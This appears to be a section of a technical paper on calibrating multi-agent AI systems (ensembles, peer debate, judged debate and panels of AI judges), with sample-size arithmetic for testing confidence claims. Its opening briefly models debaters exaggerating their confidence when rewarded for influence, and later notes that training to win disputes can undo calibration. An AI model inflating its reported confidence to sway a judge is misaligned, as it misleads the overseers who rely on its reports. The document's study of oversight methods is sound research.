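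Judged debate should not depend on the debaters' confidence, because a reward for influence raises the best report by λ/2 in the simple model of exaggeration, and debaters must defend their side anyway. The judge's probability should be right after hearing both sides, whichever side speaks first. If cooperating advisers replace the debaters, their confidence does matter, and developers must score it against the truth. Scoring it against the adviser's own choice was the mistake in Lemma 4.

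For a panel of AI judges, the main danger is usually that they all approve the same wrong answer, so the aggregator has to account for shared errors. It also needs separate error rates for approvals and rejections, because a judge's rejections can be reliable even if it approves too many wrong answers.

| Arrangement | Required of the members | Required of the aggregator or judge | How to measure it |
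|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, most-confident rule | Calibration given their rivals' confidence | A separate correction for each member | How often the most confident member is right in disputed cases |
| Ensemble, log-odds weighting | Comparable confidence that is higher for right answers | A discount for shared errors | Group confidence against accuracy, separately for unanimous and split votes |
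| Peer debate | Confidence that stays calibrated after hearing peers | A discount fitted to answers given after discussion | Calibration in each round, and harmful revisions against corrections |
| Judged debate | Arguments that expose false claims, but not calibrated confidence | Calibrated verdicts after hearing both sides | Cases with known answers, repeated with the speaking order reversed |
| Panel of AI judges | Known error rates for approvals and for rejections | A correction for errors the judges share | The share of wrong answers that the whole panel approves |

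### How much testing a claim needs

Each of these measurements requires cases with known answers, and strong claims require many. Suppose a developer wants to show that a group is right at least 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 cases without an error support the claim at the usual 95% level. If there is one error, the developer needs 473 cases in total.

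A group that is right exactly 99% of the time only just meets the standard, and it has a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires no errors in 299 cases. A group that is right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance.

The cases must also be the kind the claim is about. If members disagree on 6% of orders, collecting 300 disputed orders means going through about 5,000. In the earlier example, supporting the nine unanimous members' 99.995% confidence would take around 60,000 unanimous cases without an error.

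Similar cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose 300 orders come from 30 drugs, with ten orders each, and errors on the same drug have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, the 300 orders provide about as much evidence as 55 independent cases. Even with no errors, they would support a claim of only about 95% accuracy.

A result can also stop applying even if the models stay the same. Suppose a group is right on 99.9% of ordinary orders and 80% of unusual ones. If 1% of orders are unusual, the group is right 99.7% of the time overall, but if that share rises to 10%, its accuracy falls to 97.9%. Changing which agents talk to each other can have a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues tested an earlier correction on communication patterns it had not been trained on, its average ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The average ECE of their own method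 rose only from 0.06 to 0.07.

Lin and colleagues found that pooling results from every stage of an agent's work concealed overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. They also show that an agent can be calibrated at each step but not for the whole task. If an agent is right 90% of the time on each of two steps, it could get both right anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together. A developer who tests calibration only in the first round of a debate therefore learns little about calibration in the last round.

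Further training can also invalidate a calibration test. If developers test members for calibration and then reward them for winning disputes, they have to repeat the test on disputes between the newly trained members.
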